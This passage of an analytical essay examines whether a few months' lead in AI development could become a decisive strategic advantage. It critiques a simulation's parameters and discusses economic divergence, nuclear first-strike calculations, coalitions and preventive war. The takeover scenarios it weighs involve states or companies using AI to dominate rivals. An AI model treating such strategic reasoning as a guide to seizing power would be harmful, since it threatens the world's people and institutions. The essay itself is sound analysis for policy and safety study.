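| Medium denial | 6.2% | 67.5% |
| Strong denial | 11.5% | 92.8% |
| Strong containment | 0.8% | 19.3% |

When strong denial failed against self-reinforcing technology, it delayed the hundredfold gap by an average of only 1.3 years. Acting sooner helped, and strong denial worked against this kind of technology in about 25% of cases if the follower began early enough.

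The difference between the columns comes partly from how the simulation defines strong denial, which cuts β and μ by 30% but lowers λx by only 0.06. Since λx can be as high as 0.5, that reduction makes only 12% of the positive values in the range negative. The result shows that slightly reducing self-reinforcement isn't enough, but it doesn't show that a follower can't stop it. A policy that sharply reduced the leader's research computing might do much more.

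The 92.8% figure comes from only about 80 runs, and it is hard to reconcile with the definition of a decisive advantage. If the follower can carry out a policy that prevents the gap in nine cases out of ten, the leader's advantage in those cases was not decisive. But the follower may not be able to carry it out, because restricting a rival's chips requires control over the supply, and at present the United States, the leader, is the country restricting them.

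Sytsma concludes that acting early matters more than acting forcefully. This conclusion fits the runs with self-reinforcing technology better than the runs without it. In the runs without it, strong denial worked about equally well over a range of early starting points, and going from weak to strong denial tripled the success rate even at a fivefold gap.

### Why the shares aren't probabilities

The range for λx runs from −0.30 to 0.50, so 62.5% of the draws are positive. With these ranges, a positive λx always makes the lead grow, whether or not hardware is scarce. Sytsma's choice of range for λx therefore ensures, before the simulation starts, that the lead will grow in nearly two-thirds of the runs.

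Similar arithmetic explains the leads that shrink. When hardware is scarce and λx is negative, the hardware-reinvestment loop fails to widen the gap in a little over half of the draws. Those failures make up about 20% of all draws, almost exactly the share that converged in the simulation. If Sytsma had used an equally wide range from −0.50 to 0.30, about 40% would have converged.

Sytsma describes the results as robust. The checks included lowering capital's share of income, widening the range for depreciation, and using a 50-fold threshold instead of a 100-fold one, and each changed the results by about a percentage point or less. But the range for λx affects the outcome much more than these choices do.

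Comparing runs with and without self-reinforcing technology is more informative than looking at the overall share that reached a hundredfold gap, because the comparison depends less on how many runs of each kind there were. About 2,500 runs would have had self-reinforcing technology (a positive λx), and about 78% of those reached a hundredfold gap, compared with about 5% of the roughly 1,500 others. If only a quarter of the runs had had self-reinforcing technology and these rates had stayed the same, the overall share would have been about 23% instead of 51%.

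### Where the upper limit of 0.5 came from

Sytsma calculated the upper limit for λx as

λx ≈ θ × s × (m − 1) × 1.4 = 0.25 × 0.5 × 3 × 1.4 ≈ 0.53

and rounded it down. The 1.4 is the yearly growth rate of software that doubles every six months, and m is how many times faster it improves once AI does the research. Sytsma assumes that half of software progress matters for the quality of a country's technology (s), and that a quarter of the speed-up remains as an advantage after the follower has copied what it can (θ).

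The value of m comes from Forethought's rough guess about how much full automation would speed up software. That guess implies a speed-up of three to six times, and Sytsma used four. The value of one quarter for θ has no source.

For s, Sytsma cites evidence that better algorithms account for about 40% to 60% of AI progress. But the cited paper, *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020), estimated that the computing power used in the largest training runs grew 300,000-fold between 2012 and 2018, while algorithms became 25 times as efficient. On a logarithmic scale, algorithms contributed only a fifth of the total. Hernandez and Brown considered this an underestimate because it leaves out the progress of doing something for the first time, which they thought might be worth another factor of 100 or more. Including a factor of 100 raises the share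 to 38%. If s were a fifth, the upper limit for λx would be 0.21, and 41% of the draws would be positive instead of 62.5%.

A more basic problem is that the formula gives the speed at which a leader with automated research would pull away, which is what φ measures, but the model multiplies λx by the gap, so the speed rises as the gap grows. With λx at 0.5, a leader that is twice as good pulls away at 0.35 a year, and one that is a hundred times as good at 2.3 a year. The calculation justifies a constant advantage in speed, but not one that grows with the gap.

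One can get a more direct estimate from the earlier equation for self-improvement. If two developers follow the same path and share nothing, a small gap between them grows at (1 − 1/r) times the growth rate of their software, where r is the returns to software research. Copying at rate c reduces this, so

λx = (1 − 1/r)·g − c

If r is 1.2 and software doubles every month, the self-improvement term is 1.4 a year. A copying time of six months makes c 2 a year, so λx is −0.6 and the gap closes. If the doubling time then falls to half a month and copying doesn't speed up, λx rises to 0.8 and the gap grows. λx therefore changes sign partway through the acceleration. Both values lie outside Sytsma's range.

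### What happens if the parameters change

Sytsma's model keeps λx constant for 20 years. With λx at 0.25, the middle of the positive range, a leader whose technology starts out twice as good as the follower's would end up with technology 2¹⁴⁸ (a 45-digit number) times as good. Real self-improvement would hit limits long before that, and the follower could then start to catch up.

Catching up may also be faster than the simulation allows. With λx at −0.30, the lowest value in the range, the technology gap takes 2.3 years to halve. With a copying time of six months (λx = −2), it halves in about four months. Sytsma's variable covers technology throughout an economy, which probably spreads more slowly than methods for building AI, so a slower rate is reasonable. But in the flywheel example, changing λx from −0.2 to −2 cuts the growth of the gap from 0.7 to 0.17 a year.

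In a footnote, Sytsma notes that followers might catch up more strongly as the gap widens, which could turn unlimited divergence into a very large but finite gap. The gap need not be very large. Suppose λx is 0.3 when the two are level and falls by 0.03 for each unit of the technology gap. The gap then stops growing at 10 units, where the leader's technology is about 22,000 times as good. If λx falls by 0.1 per unit instead, the gap stops growing at 3 units, where the leader's technology is only about 20 times as good.

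The study of AI leaderboards by Raman and colleagues doesn't settle which is closer to reality. A constant negative λx already predicts that developers improve more where they trail, but for the footnote to be right, improvement would have to rise more than in proportion to the gap.

### What a model of gaps can't show

Sytsma's equations don't include how fast either economy grows, so they can't be used to convert an income gap into a lead in years. A follower with a hundredth of the leader's income is 48 years behind if its income grows 10% a year, but less than seven years behind if its income doubles every year.

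*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) avoids this problem by giving the follower its own equation, which combines research and copying much as the earlier catch-up equation does. In Gan's main example, the follower is six months behind but needs 12 months to catch a leader that stops, because 81% of its initial progress comes from copying and there is less left to copy as it gets closer. A follower that depended more on the leader would take longer to close the same gap, which Sytsma's model can't show. Gan chose the numbers to fit a scenario, so they aren't measurements of any real country.

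Tracking only the gap also leaves out anything that speeds up both sides equally. In Sytsma's model, copying can only narrow the gap, whereas in Burtsev's simulations, copying can also speed up the leader.

### If AI can't replace all human labor

Sytsma assumes that AI is a perfect substitute for human labor, so a country can add as much labor as its hardware can run. The simulation draws AI's productivity from a range of 1 to 16 times a person's. The upper figure assumes an AI that works around the clock, about four times as long as a person, and gets four times as much done per hour.

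According to an appendix that relaxes the assumption of perfect substitution, a leader can still gain a decisive economic advantage if the elasticity of substitution between people and AI is above 1. Below 1, human labor becomes a bottleneck. Suppose the leader has AI labor worth 1,000 workers for each person and the follower has AI labor worth 10 workers for each person. The table uses the appendix's formula to show how much the leader's effective labor exceeds the follower's.

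| Elasticity of substitution | Leader's advantage in effective labor |
|---|---|
| Perfect substitutes | 91-fold |
| 2 | 61-fold |
| 0.5 | 1.1-fold |

With an elasticity of 0.5, income could still diverge if the leader's technology also made its people far more productive, but the leader could no longer get far ahead just by running more AI.

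## When a lead of months becomes decisive

A leader with much better AI still has to turn it into power that its rivals can't resist. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) counts a strategic advantage as decisive only if the leader can sustain it indefinitely. A leader could gain such an advantage through military strength, economic size, or control over who else builds advanced AI. These routes differ in how large a lead they require and how much time they give the leader.

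### Three thresholds

To dominate militarily, the leader has to be able to defeat every rival without suffering damage it considers unacceptable. Against a country without nuclear weapons, a lead equivalent to a few decades of ordinary progress might be enough. Against a nuclear power, the leader also has to prevent almost all retaliation. It has to act before its rivals field equally good weapons or a defense against its own.

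To dominate economically, the leader has to produce more than half of the world's output and keep growing faster than everybody else. This probably takes years, because factories and power stations take time to build even with excellent designs.

To control further AI development, the leader only has to stop others from building AI as good as its own, whether by sabotage, threats or holding most of the chips. It has to do this before its time lead runs out. But if it succeeds, its rivals stop catching up, and it can take years over the other two.

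In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney describes a rough sequence in which a country with a large enough lead in AI interferes with its adversaries' AI development, then builds up an economic, industrial and eventually military advantage. Delaney adds that a leader might be almost certain to defeat a rival and still decide that the losses, perhaps including some of its own cities, would be too great.

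### Does the lead needed shrink as progress speeds up?

The best-known argument that months could be enough is Kokotajlo's. In the version he set out in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, it goes roughly like this:

1. During and after the Industrial Revolution, a 30-year lead in technology was enough for one power to defeat everybody else.
2. When progress speeds up, the lead needed shrinks in proportion. At 10 times the pace of the Industrial Revolution, three years would be enough, and at 100 times the pace, 0.3 years (less than four months).
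3. Technological leads of 0.3 to 3 years are fairly common today, and an AI project could plausibly have one.
4. The leading project has a reasonable chance of keeping such a lead for the few years that the transition takes.

Kokotajlo withdrew his support for the fourth premise after noticing that leads in time shrink when everyone speeds up. He still stands by the first and third, and he offers the second as a plausible conjecture. He supports the second by arguing that a 30-year lead was probably not enough during much of earlier history, when technology changed slowly.

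Kokotajlo's evidence for the first premise is mostly about weapons. He points out that iron-hulled steamships made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860, and that planes in a dogfight against models from 30 years earlier would be limited only by their ammunition. He also estimates that Germany in 1939 would have had about a 90% chance of beating the entire world of 1910.

One reader objected that the world of 1910 couldn't provide supplies the German army depended on, including good enough steel and enough fuel, which would soon have run out. Kokotajlo answered that Germany could have conquered western Europe before its economy collapsed, or reorganized its industry within a year or two. The reader replied that Germany hadn't stockpiled enough fuel or munitions for such a conquest, and Kokotajlo conceded that this might be right.

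The objection doesn't refute the first premise, because a country that pulls ahead gradually can build up its own suppliers along the way. It does more damage to the second premise. A power that was 30 years ahead in 1940 would have had 30 years to build the ships, train the crews and work out how to use them. If research moves 100 times faster, a leader with 30 years' worth of extra designs has had less than four months to do the same. The lead needed shrinks in proportion only if building and training speed up as much as research does.

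The same reader cited the American invasion of Afghanistan as a real example. Most of the serious weapons there dated from the Soviet war that ended in 1989, so the United States had something like the technological lead Kokotajlo described, yet it still failed politically. But the United States was trying to remake a government and keep it in power for two decades. A leader that only wanted to shut down its rivals' AI projects would have a much easier task.

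Whether a lead is decisive also depends on the size of the group that holds it. The 30-year figure comes from great powers, which are already a sizable part of the world. Another critic pointed out that an AI project spending $1 billion a year is about 1/100,000 of the world economy, so it is about 17 doublings away from matching the rest of the world. Kokotajlo answered that small groups have often taken over large ones. He imagines a company taking over the US government through lobbying, activism and some trickery, without fighting it. He and Christiano disagree mostly about companies. Christiano doubted that a company could do this, but agreed that a major power might pull ahead and "eventually be able to win a war handily", and that this would take less and less time as progress accelerated.

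### The limits of a six-month window

If progress is ten times as fast as today, a developer with a six-month lead is ahead by what would take five years at today's pace. The leader still has only six months before the follower reaches its present level.

Whether a six-month lead is long enough depends on what the leader wants to build. If a new weapon takes three months to build and deploy, the leader will have it in service three months before the follower knows how to make one. If it takes two years, the follower will have known how to make it for 18 months by the time the leader's is ready. The follower will still finish its own version six months after the leader, but it can use those 18 months to prepare a defense, look for allies or attack first.

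Slow deployment also delays the benefit of faster research. Suppose research speeds up tenfold today, each side builds its own AI, and weapons take two years to get from design to service. For the next two years, both armies will receive weapons designed before the acceleration, so the leader's weapons will be ahead by six months of ordinary progress, although its laboratories will soon be five years ahead. The full five-year advantage reaches the battlefield after two and a half years. By then the leader's software may have reached its limit, and the follower's AI may be just as good.

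A leader that is months ahead would therefore do best with capabilities it can deploy quickly. Hacking tools and AI workers need only existing computers, while warships and missile defenses need factories. This is another reason to think control over AI development is the threshold a leader would reach first.

*AI 2027*, a detailed scenario by Kokotajlo, Lifland and others, shows how slow the physical part might be even if research is extremely fast. As Lifland explains in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, AI goes from automating coding to superintelligence in about a year. China is a few months behind because it has stolen the leading American company's model. An industrial explosion, in which robots build more robots, follows in 2028. In both of the scenario's endings, the two countries make a deal and neither conquers the other. In the ending where the American company slows down to make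 its AI safer, it can't be sure it has succeeded, because its lead is only a few months. A scenario isn't evidence of what will happen, but this one doesn't end in conquest even though the people who wrote it expect a very fast takeoff.

### Outgrowing the rest of the world

In an article for Forethought, Davidson asks whether a leader could become dominant without attacking anyone. If growth accelerates as economies get larger, as in the hyperbolic model described earlier, the largest economy pulls away from the others until it produces more than 99% of world output. Davidson considers four objections.

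He first argues that countries that trade grow together, so the largest trading bloc pulls ahead. The United States produces about a quarter of world output. If all the other countries formed a bloc, it would produce the other three-quarters and outgrow the United States. A country therefore needs more than half of world output before it can outgrow the rest.

Davidson thinks a lead in AI might raise the United States' share of world output above half. Britain's share rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and he estimates that a similar increase would bring the American share to about 70%. A 25% share can't rise eightfold, but if the ratio of American output to everyone else's did, from 1:3 to 8:3, the American share would be 73%. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half of world output.

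The second objection is that no country is self-sufficient. The United States can't make advanced chips alone, for example, and would have to rediscover much of what ASML knows. Davidson imagines that a sudden end to trade would cut every country's output by two thirds. The United States would still have more than half of total output, and it would recover quickly if growth was fast enough. Tripling output takes 19 months if it doubles every year and 11 days if it doubles every week. A leader in this position might not have to stop trading, since threatening to stop could win it a favorable deal.

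This reply assumes that both sides lose the same share of their output. Suppose the United States produces 60 of every 100 units of world output, and ending trade cuts its output to a third but everyone else's only to a half. The United States then falls from 60 to 20 and the rest of the world from 40 to 20, so the American majority is gone. Losses could be unequal like this if other countries made more of the inputs that were hardest to replace.

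Davidson finds his third objection, diffusion, the most convincing. Japan and China grew much faster than the United States for parts of the twentieth century by adopting technology that already existed. A country that wanted to block diffusion would need the government effort described earlier, and the lost sales would make it poorer in the short run. Davidson sees two likely ways that diffusion could be blocked. A small group might seize power and use obedient AI to run the government and the economy, or the United States and its allies might extend today's export controls to outgrow authoritarian countries.

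The last objection is that forming a bloc sets a precedent for splitting it. If 51 out of 100 equal players can form a bloc and leave the other 49 behind, 26 of the 51 can later do the same to the remaining 25. The players might foresee this and never form the first bloc. Davidson thinks that a shared ideology could hold a bloc together, and that a single country doesn't have this problem because its government can stop part of its economy from breaking away.

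He tentatively concludes that the leading AI country probably could outgrow the rest of the world, but only if it makes a concerted effort to block diffusion. He says he is most uncertain about how strong diffusion will be once AI can do all human work.

Even then, outgrowing everyone takes much longer than a few months. A country that goes from 60% of world output to 99% has to grow 66-fold relative to everyone else, which is about six doublings. If its economy doubles every year and the others double every two years, this takes 12 years. The leader would have to renew a lead of a few months in AI many times over, or stop its rivals from getting equally good AI.

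### Nuclear weapons

A much larger economy doesn't let a country dictate to one that can destroy its cities. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organization, Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace point out that the United States and South Korea together have about 1,000 times North Korea's economic output and still can't force it to do much.

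Aschenbrenner, quoted by Amadori and colleagues, claims that the military advantage of a leader in AI "would be decisive even against nuclear deterrents". The leader would have to take away its rival's second strike, the ability to answer a nuclear attack with a devastating one. Lalwani describes three ways to do it. The leader could destroy all the rival's nuclear weapons at once, cut the communications that carry the order to launch, or shoot down the missiles that survive a first strike.

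Submarines are the hardest target. As Winter-Levy explained in an interview, radar barely works in seawater, the oceans are noisy, and navies design submarines to be so quiet that they sometimes collide with each other. Each submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads, so missing one could be catastrophic. AI could combine data from thousands of sensors to find submarines, but the rival can respond with decoys, including recordings of a submarine played through underwater speakers. Many such defenses don't need advanced technology, so a country that is behind in AI can still use them.

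Communications may be more vulnerable, but an attacker who cuts them could still face retaliation. British submarines carry a letter from the prime minister that may tell the commander to retaliate if Britain has been destroyed. During the Cold War, the Soviet Union built a system to launch retaliation automatically if an attack killed its leaders.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a simple formula for when a first strike is worth the risk. If π is the chance that the strike works, D the damage from retaliation if it fails, and I the cost of the attack itself, the attacker gains on average only if victory is worth more than

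V = (I + (1 − π)D) / π

If I is small enough to ignore, victory has to be worth at least 1/9 of the damage failure would cause when the chance of success is 90%, and at least 1/99 when the chance is 99%.

A 90% chance of success is hard to reach when there are many targets. Suppose a rival has 100 nuclear weapons in separate places, and the leader has a 99% chance of destroying each one. The leader's chance of destroying all of them is only 37%, and victory would have to be worth 1.7 times the damage from failure to justify an attack. To have a 90% chance of destroying them all, the leader needs a 99.9% chance of destroying each one.

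The leader also has to know that its figures are right. An engineer would need about 3,000 tests in a row without a failure to be 95% confident that something works at least 99.9% of the time, but the leader can't run even one full test against a rival's submarines or communications, because it might look like the start of a war. Simulations help only as far as the leader knows the systems it is simulating, which countries keep very secret. Better AI could improve the simulations, but the leader would have the same trouble verifying the AI's advice. Lalwani questions whether a president would stake the country on an AI system's assurance that it had found every weapon.

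*Strategic Preemption* argues that a race to human-level AI differs from a nuclear standoff because the loser has no second strike. But this assumes that the winner dominates the loser completely, which is the point in dispute. If the follower still has working nuclear weapons when it loses the race, D is as large as before.

Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, makes the best case on the other side, arguing that nuclear arsenals have been protected only by the enormous cost of finding and destroying them, not by physics. If a missile costs $1 million and an interceptor costs $10 million, the defender will lose a spending race. If AI brings the cost of the leader's interceptors down to $100,000 while the rival's missiles still cost $1 million, the rival has to spend ten times as much on each extra missile as the leader spends on stopping it. Pimpale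 expects that by the mid-2030s a leader will be able to build fleets of satellites and underwater drones that track submarines, and put tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit.

Pimpale forecasts that AI could make military hardware ten times cheaper, but the argument assumes that the cost of an interceptor falls a hundredfold, from $10 million to $100,000. A tenfold reduction would make the interceptor cost the same as the missile, so only a richer country could count on winning. The argument also assumes that the rival's costs don't fall. A rival six months behind would have cheap missiles six months after the leader had cheap interceptors, long before the leader could finish projects of this size. Pimpale's argument therefore applies to a gap that lasts for years, or to one that the leader prevents the rival from closing.

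A leader might accept less than complete success. Winter-Levy describes a long dispute among nuclear experts. Most academics think it hardly matters whether 10% or all of a large arsenal survives, since either would be devastating. American policymakers have long assumed that losing two cities is very different from losing 20, and that being able to limit the damage makes threats more believable. If the policymakers are right, an AI lead could give a country more bargaining power well before it could safely attack. But this would still be far from dominance, and leaders don't always use the power they have. The United States was the only nuclear power for several years after 1945 and didn't attack the Soviet Union.

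Very fast progress is the hardest case for people who trust deterrence. Winter-Levy says the outcome depends on whether AI creates new military advantages faster than threatened countries can adapt. Rivals can easily see new satellites and interceptors, but they might not know if a country got much better at finding their submarines by analyzing data it already collects. He still expects testing, military planning and political decisions to take much longer than the technical breakthrough. Those delays would use up much of a six-month lead.

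### Coalitions and attacks on the leader

The other countries could work together to catch up by sharing their research and refusing to sell the leader what it needs. Kokotajlo argued in 2019 that sharing AI research would be harder than organizing a trade embargo, because progress depends on a few exceptional people talking face to face. He added that a successful coalition would itself count as a project, so one project could still end up with a decisive advantage.

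His first reply has become weaker. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* argues that strategic advantage may soon depend less on scarce experts and more on computing power and energy. Countries can pool chips more easily than talent. Suppose the leader has 40% of the world's AI chips and four followers have 15% each. The leader has almost three times as many as any one follower, but the followers together have one and a half times as many as the leader. His second reply is right but changes the subject, since a coalition of most of the world is much less likely to conquer the world than a single company or state is.

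Rivals could also attack, which Delaney thinks is most likely if the transition takes months to years. Rivals might notice a faster transition too late, and a slower one might never give the leader a decisive advantage. He estimates a 70% chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone had superintelligence. If so, he gives a 60% chance that China would attack American AI projects seriously enough to delay them by at least six months, and a 60% chance that the United States would then back down. Multiplying these gives about a 25% chance that all three happen. The three estimates are one person's guesses, and multiplying them assumes that the steps are independent, which they may not be.

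States might act on the belief that a lead is decisive even if it isn't. *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash) examines when a state would go to war to keep a rival from gaining a decisive lead. The newsletter Import AI quotes the paper's finding that such a war is most likely if leaders expect explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect whoever is first to stay ahead. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports a similar result from exercises on how the US government should respond to human-level AI. Participants who thought the first country to get it would gain an advantage wanted a more aggressive response, even though it meant bypassing the government's normal procedures.

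A frightened follower can also make war more likely without attacking. Pimpale expects the follower to build more weapons and rely more on launching them at the first warning. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that military AI could leave less time for decisions in a crisis, and that countries might let AI decide whether to launch. So a lead can put the leader in more danger even if it would never have let the leader win.

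### Putting the parameters together

The table lists the quantities that matter most and what happens when each one rises.

| Parameter | Effect on the capability gap | Effect on the chance that the lead becomes decisive |
|---|---|---|
| Initial time lead | Widens it | Raises it |
| Speed-up from AI research | Widens it if each developer must build its own AI | Raises it in that case; if everyone shares the speed-up, the time lead shrinks and the chance falls |
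| Copying time | Widens it | Raises it |
| Share of progress that is private | Widens it | Raises it |
| Substitutability of compute (how well AI labor can replace it) | Widens it if the leader's advantage is in AI labor | Raises it for a leader in software; makes a lead in chips matter less |
| Height of the plateau | Lets it grow larger and last longer | Raises it |
| Deployment time | None | Lowers it, because the follower may catch up first |

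To see how they combine, take the earlier catch-up equation and add the private share, p:

G′ = p(g − s) − cG

G is the capability gap in doublings, g and s are the speeds of the leader's and the follower's own research, and 1/c is the copying time. Both developers can use any discovery that either makes public, so only the private share of the difference in speed widens the gap.

Suppose two developers are each doubling their AI's capability every six months, and the leader is six months ahead when it automates its research. The follower automates its own research when it reaches the same level. Automation gives each developer 1,000 times as much research labor, but how much this speeds up research depends on the elasticity of substitution between labor and compute. Nobody knows how large a lead must be to be decisive, but suppose the leader's AI must remain at least 32 times as capable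 as the follower's for as long as deployment takes.

| | Parity | Stable gap | Dominance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial time lead | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months |
| Elasticity between labor and compute | 0.5 | 0.71 | 0.83 |
| Resulting speed-up | 2-fold | 5-fold | 10-fold |
| Follower's research speed once automated | Same as the leader's | Half the leader's | Same as the leader's |
| Copying time | 3 months | 6 months | No copying |
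| Private share | 50% | 80% | 100% |
| Gain before the plateau | 1,000-fold | No plateau in sight | 1,000,000-fold |
| Deployment time | 24 months | 24 months | 9 months |
| Ratio of leader to follower | Under 1.02 after a year | Settles at 4 | Peaks at about 1,000 |
| Time above a ratio of 32 | None | None | About 12 months |

In the parity case, the leader's AI researchers can't do much more than double its pace because compute is scarce. The follower copies faster than the leader pulls away, automates its own research within two months, and has almost caught up after a year.

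In the second case, the follower has fewer chips, so its research stays half as fast. The leader gains 2.5 doublings on it every six months, and 80% of that gain, or 2 doublings, is private. With a copying time of six months, the gap settles at 2 doublings. The leader stays four times as capable as the follower and a little over two months ahead for as long as progress continues. It could profit a great deal from this lead, but it never comes close to being 32 times as capable.

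In the dominance case, the leader doubles ten times in six months while the follower doubles once. The ratio between them passes 32 in less than three months and reaches about 1,000 after six, when the follower automates its own research. The ratio stays there until the leader reaches the plateau at month 12. The follower then narrows the gap, and the ratio falls below 32 at month 15. The leader needs nine months to deploy what its AI has designed, so it finishes about three months before the ratio falls below 32. If it uses those months to stop the follower's AI development, the follower never catches up.

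Changing one of these values is enough to prevent this. With a deployment time of 24 months, the follower would catch up at month 18, before the leader had finished. With an initial lead of two months, the ratio would peak at 10. With a copying delay of three months, the ratio would never exceed 23.
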